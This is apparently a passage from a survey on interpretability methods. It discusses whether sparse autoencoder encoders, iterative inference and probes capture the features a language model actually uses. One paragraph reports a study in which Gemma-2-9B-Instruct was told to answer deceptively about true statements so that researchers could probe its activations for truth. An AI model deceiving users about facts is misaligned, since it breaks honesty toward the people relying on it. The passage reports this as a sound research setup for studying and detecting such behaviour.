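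Errors in such readings would normally grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correcting layers, which reduce interference in the superposed code. If trained networks contain anything similar, small false readings like those an SAE encoder produces might not affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found some weak evidence for this in GPT-2 Small, where activation vectors are surrounded by plateaus within which small changes barely affect the model's output.

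Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can represent exponentially many. This further supports the defence of weak encoders, because activations could contain many features that the network has no capacity to compute with, and a sufficiently strong decoder might find them. However, according to the survey, the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, with fixed depth and precision. It does not constrain a network specialized for one task, and it does not show which features a particular model leaves unused.

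Evidence from trained networks is limited to small examples. The survey describes one by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. With squared error, the network computed the function for only half of the features. With a fourth-power loss, it did so for all of them, with five to seven neurons per feature and 10 to 12 features per neuron. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. So trained networks can read features from groups of neurons, but whether they do depends on the loss.

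### Readable features that the model does not use

Hänni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that an encoder's weakness filters out features the model doesn't use. They prove that a wide enough MLP with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. A linear probe could therefore find these ANDs, even though nobody trained the network to compute them and nothing in it uses them. They conclude that researchers should be cautious about how many SAE features a model uses.

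Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and used a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether a statement was true. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

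Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the answer's sensitivity to them changed the model's answer on 13 percent of statements with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the contrast was smaller, at 12.2 percent for features high on both rankings, 8.5 percent for those high only for the probe, and 1.0 percent for random features. Some contrast is expected, because one ranking measures the answer's sensitivity directly. Still, a single-pass encoder had found many features that carry information about truth but have little influence on the answer.

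Conversely, a weak probe can recover little from activations that matter to the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the prediction. The middle-layer tokens might pass on intermediate signals rather than the count itself, so the probes did not necessarily miss a count that was there.

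A more powerful encoder would not show whether the model uses the features it finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that an MLP probe can find properties that a linear probe cannot, but that neither shows whether the model depends on them. A more direct approach is to train features to predict what happens later in the model. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's sparse features to predict those of the next layer, and tie the last layer's features to the model's output distribution. In eight language models, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than in comparable baselines. Predicting the next layer's features still does not prove that the model computes them that way.

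### A test that could decide

If iterative methods are too strong, changing a feature that they detect but the encoder misses should not affect the model's behavior in the expected way. To test this, researchers could keep one dictionary fixed and choose an atom with a known effect, such as making certain words more likely. They would then collect inputs on which only iterative inference gives the atom a positive coefficient, subtract the atom's contribution from the activations, and measure whether those words become less likely by the predicted amount.

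Such a test needs a control, because any component that reads the atom's direction linearly will respond to the subtraction whether or not the feature was present. Researchers would also have to check that, before the intervention, the words were more likely than on similar inputs where neither method detects the atom. Inputs where only the encoder detects the atom, like the false activation of d4, would provide the reverse test.

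Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest causal result is the RAVEL test, in which the dictionary of Vafaii and colleagues gave better control over the model than single-pass SAEs did, while another iterative method gave worse control. The methods used different dictionaries, so the test did not isolate the features that only iterative inference detects. The probing results in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* measure what classifiers can extract from the codes and involve no intervention on the model.

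In Google DeepMind's substitution test, gradient pursuit preserved the language model's predictions better than the encoder did. If the model could access nothing that gradient pursuit added, its predictions would not have improved, so the result is some indirect evidence against the strongest version of the worry. But the test evaluated whole reconstructions, which could still include individual features that the model never uses.

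### What the defence can justify

The argument for a weaker encoder is most convincing when a researcher wants to know what information individual neurons in the next layer can extract. A single-pass encoder is then a reasonable model of those neurons, and a method that infers hidden causes may be unsuited to that question. This can justify choosing an SAE, especially since it takes little compute. But it does not show that the SAE has learned the model's own readouts, which requires evidence from the model's weights or from interventions.

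The argument also weakens any appeal to sparse-coding theory. Nelson and colleagues note that practical identifiability theory exists only for the usual sparse-coding solutions. Those theorems concern the causes that generated an activation vector. If a researcher treats an encoder's activation as an estimate of such a cause, the theorems are relevant, but the amortization gap is an error the researcher has to bound. If the activation is supposed to measure what the next layer reads, the gap may not matter, but a theorem about recovering causes is no reason to believe the measurement is right.
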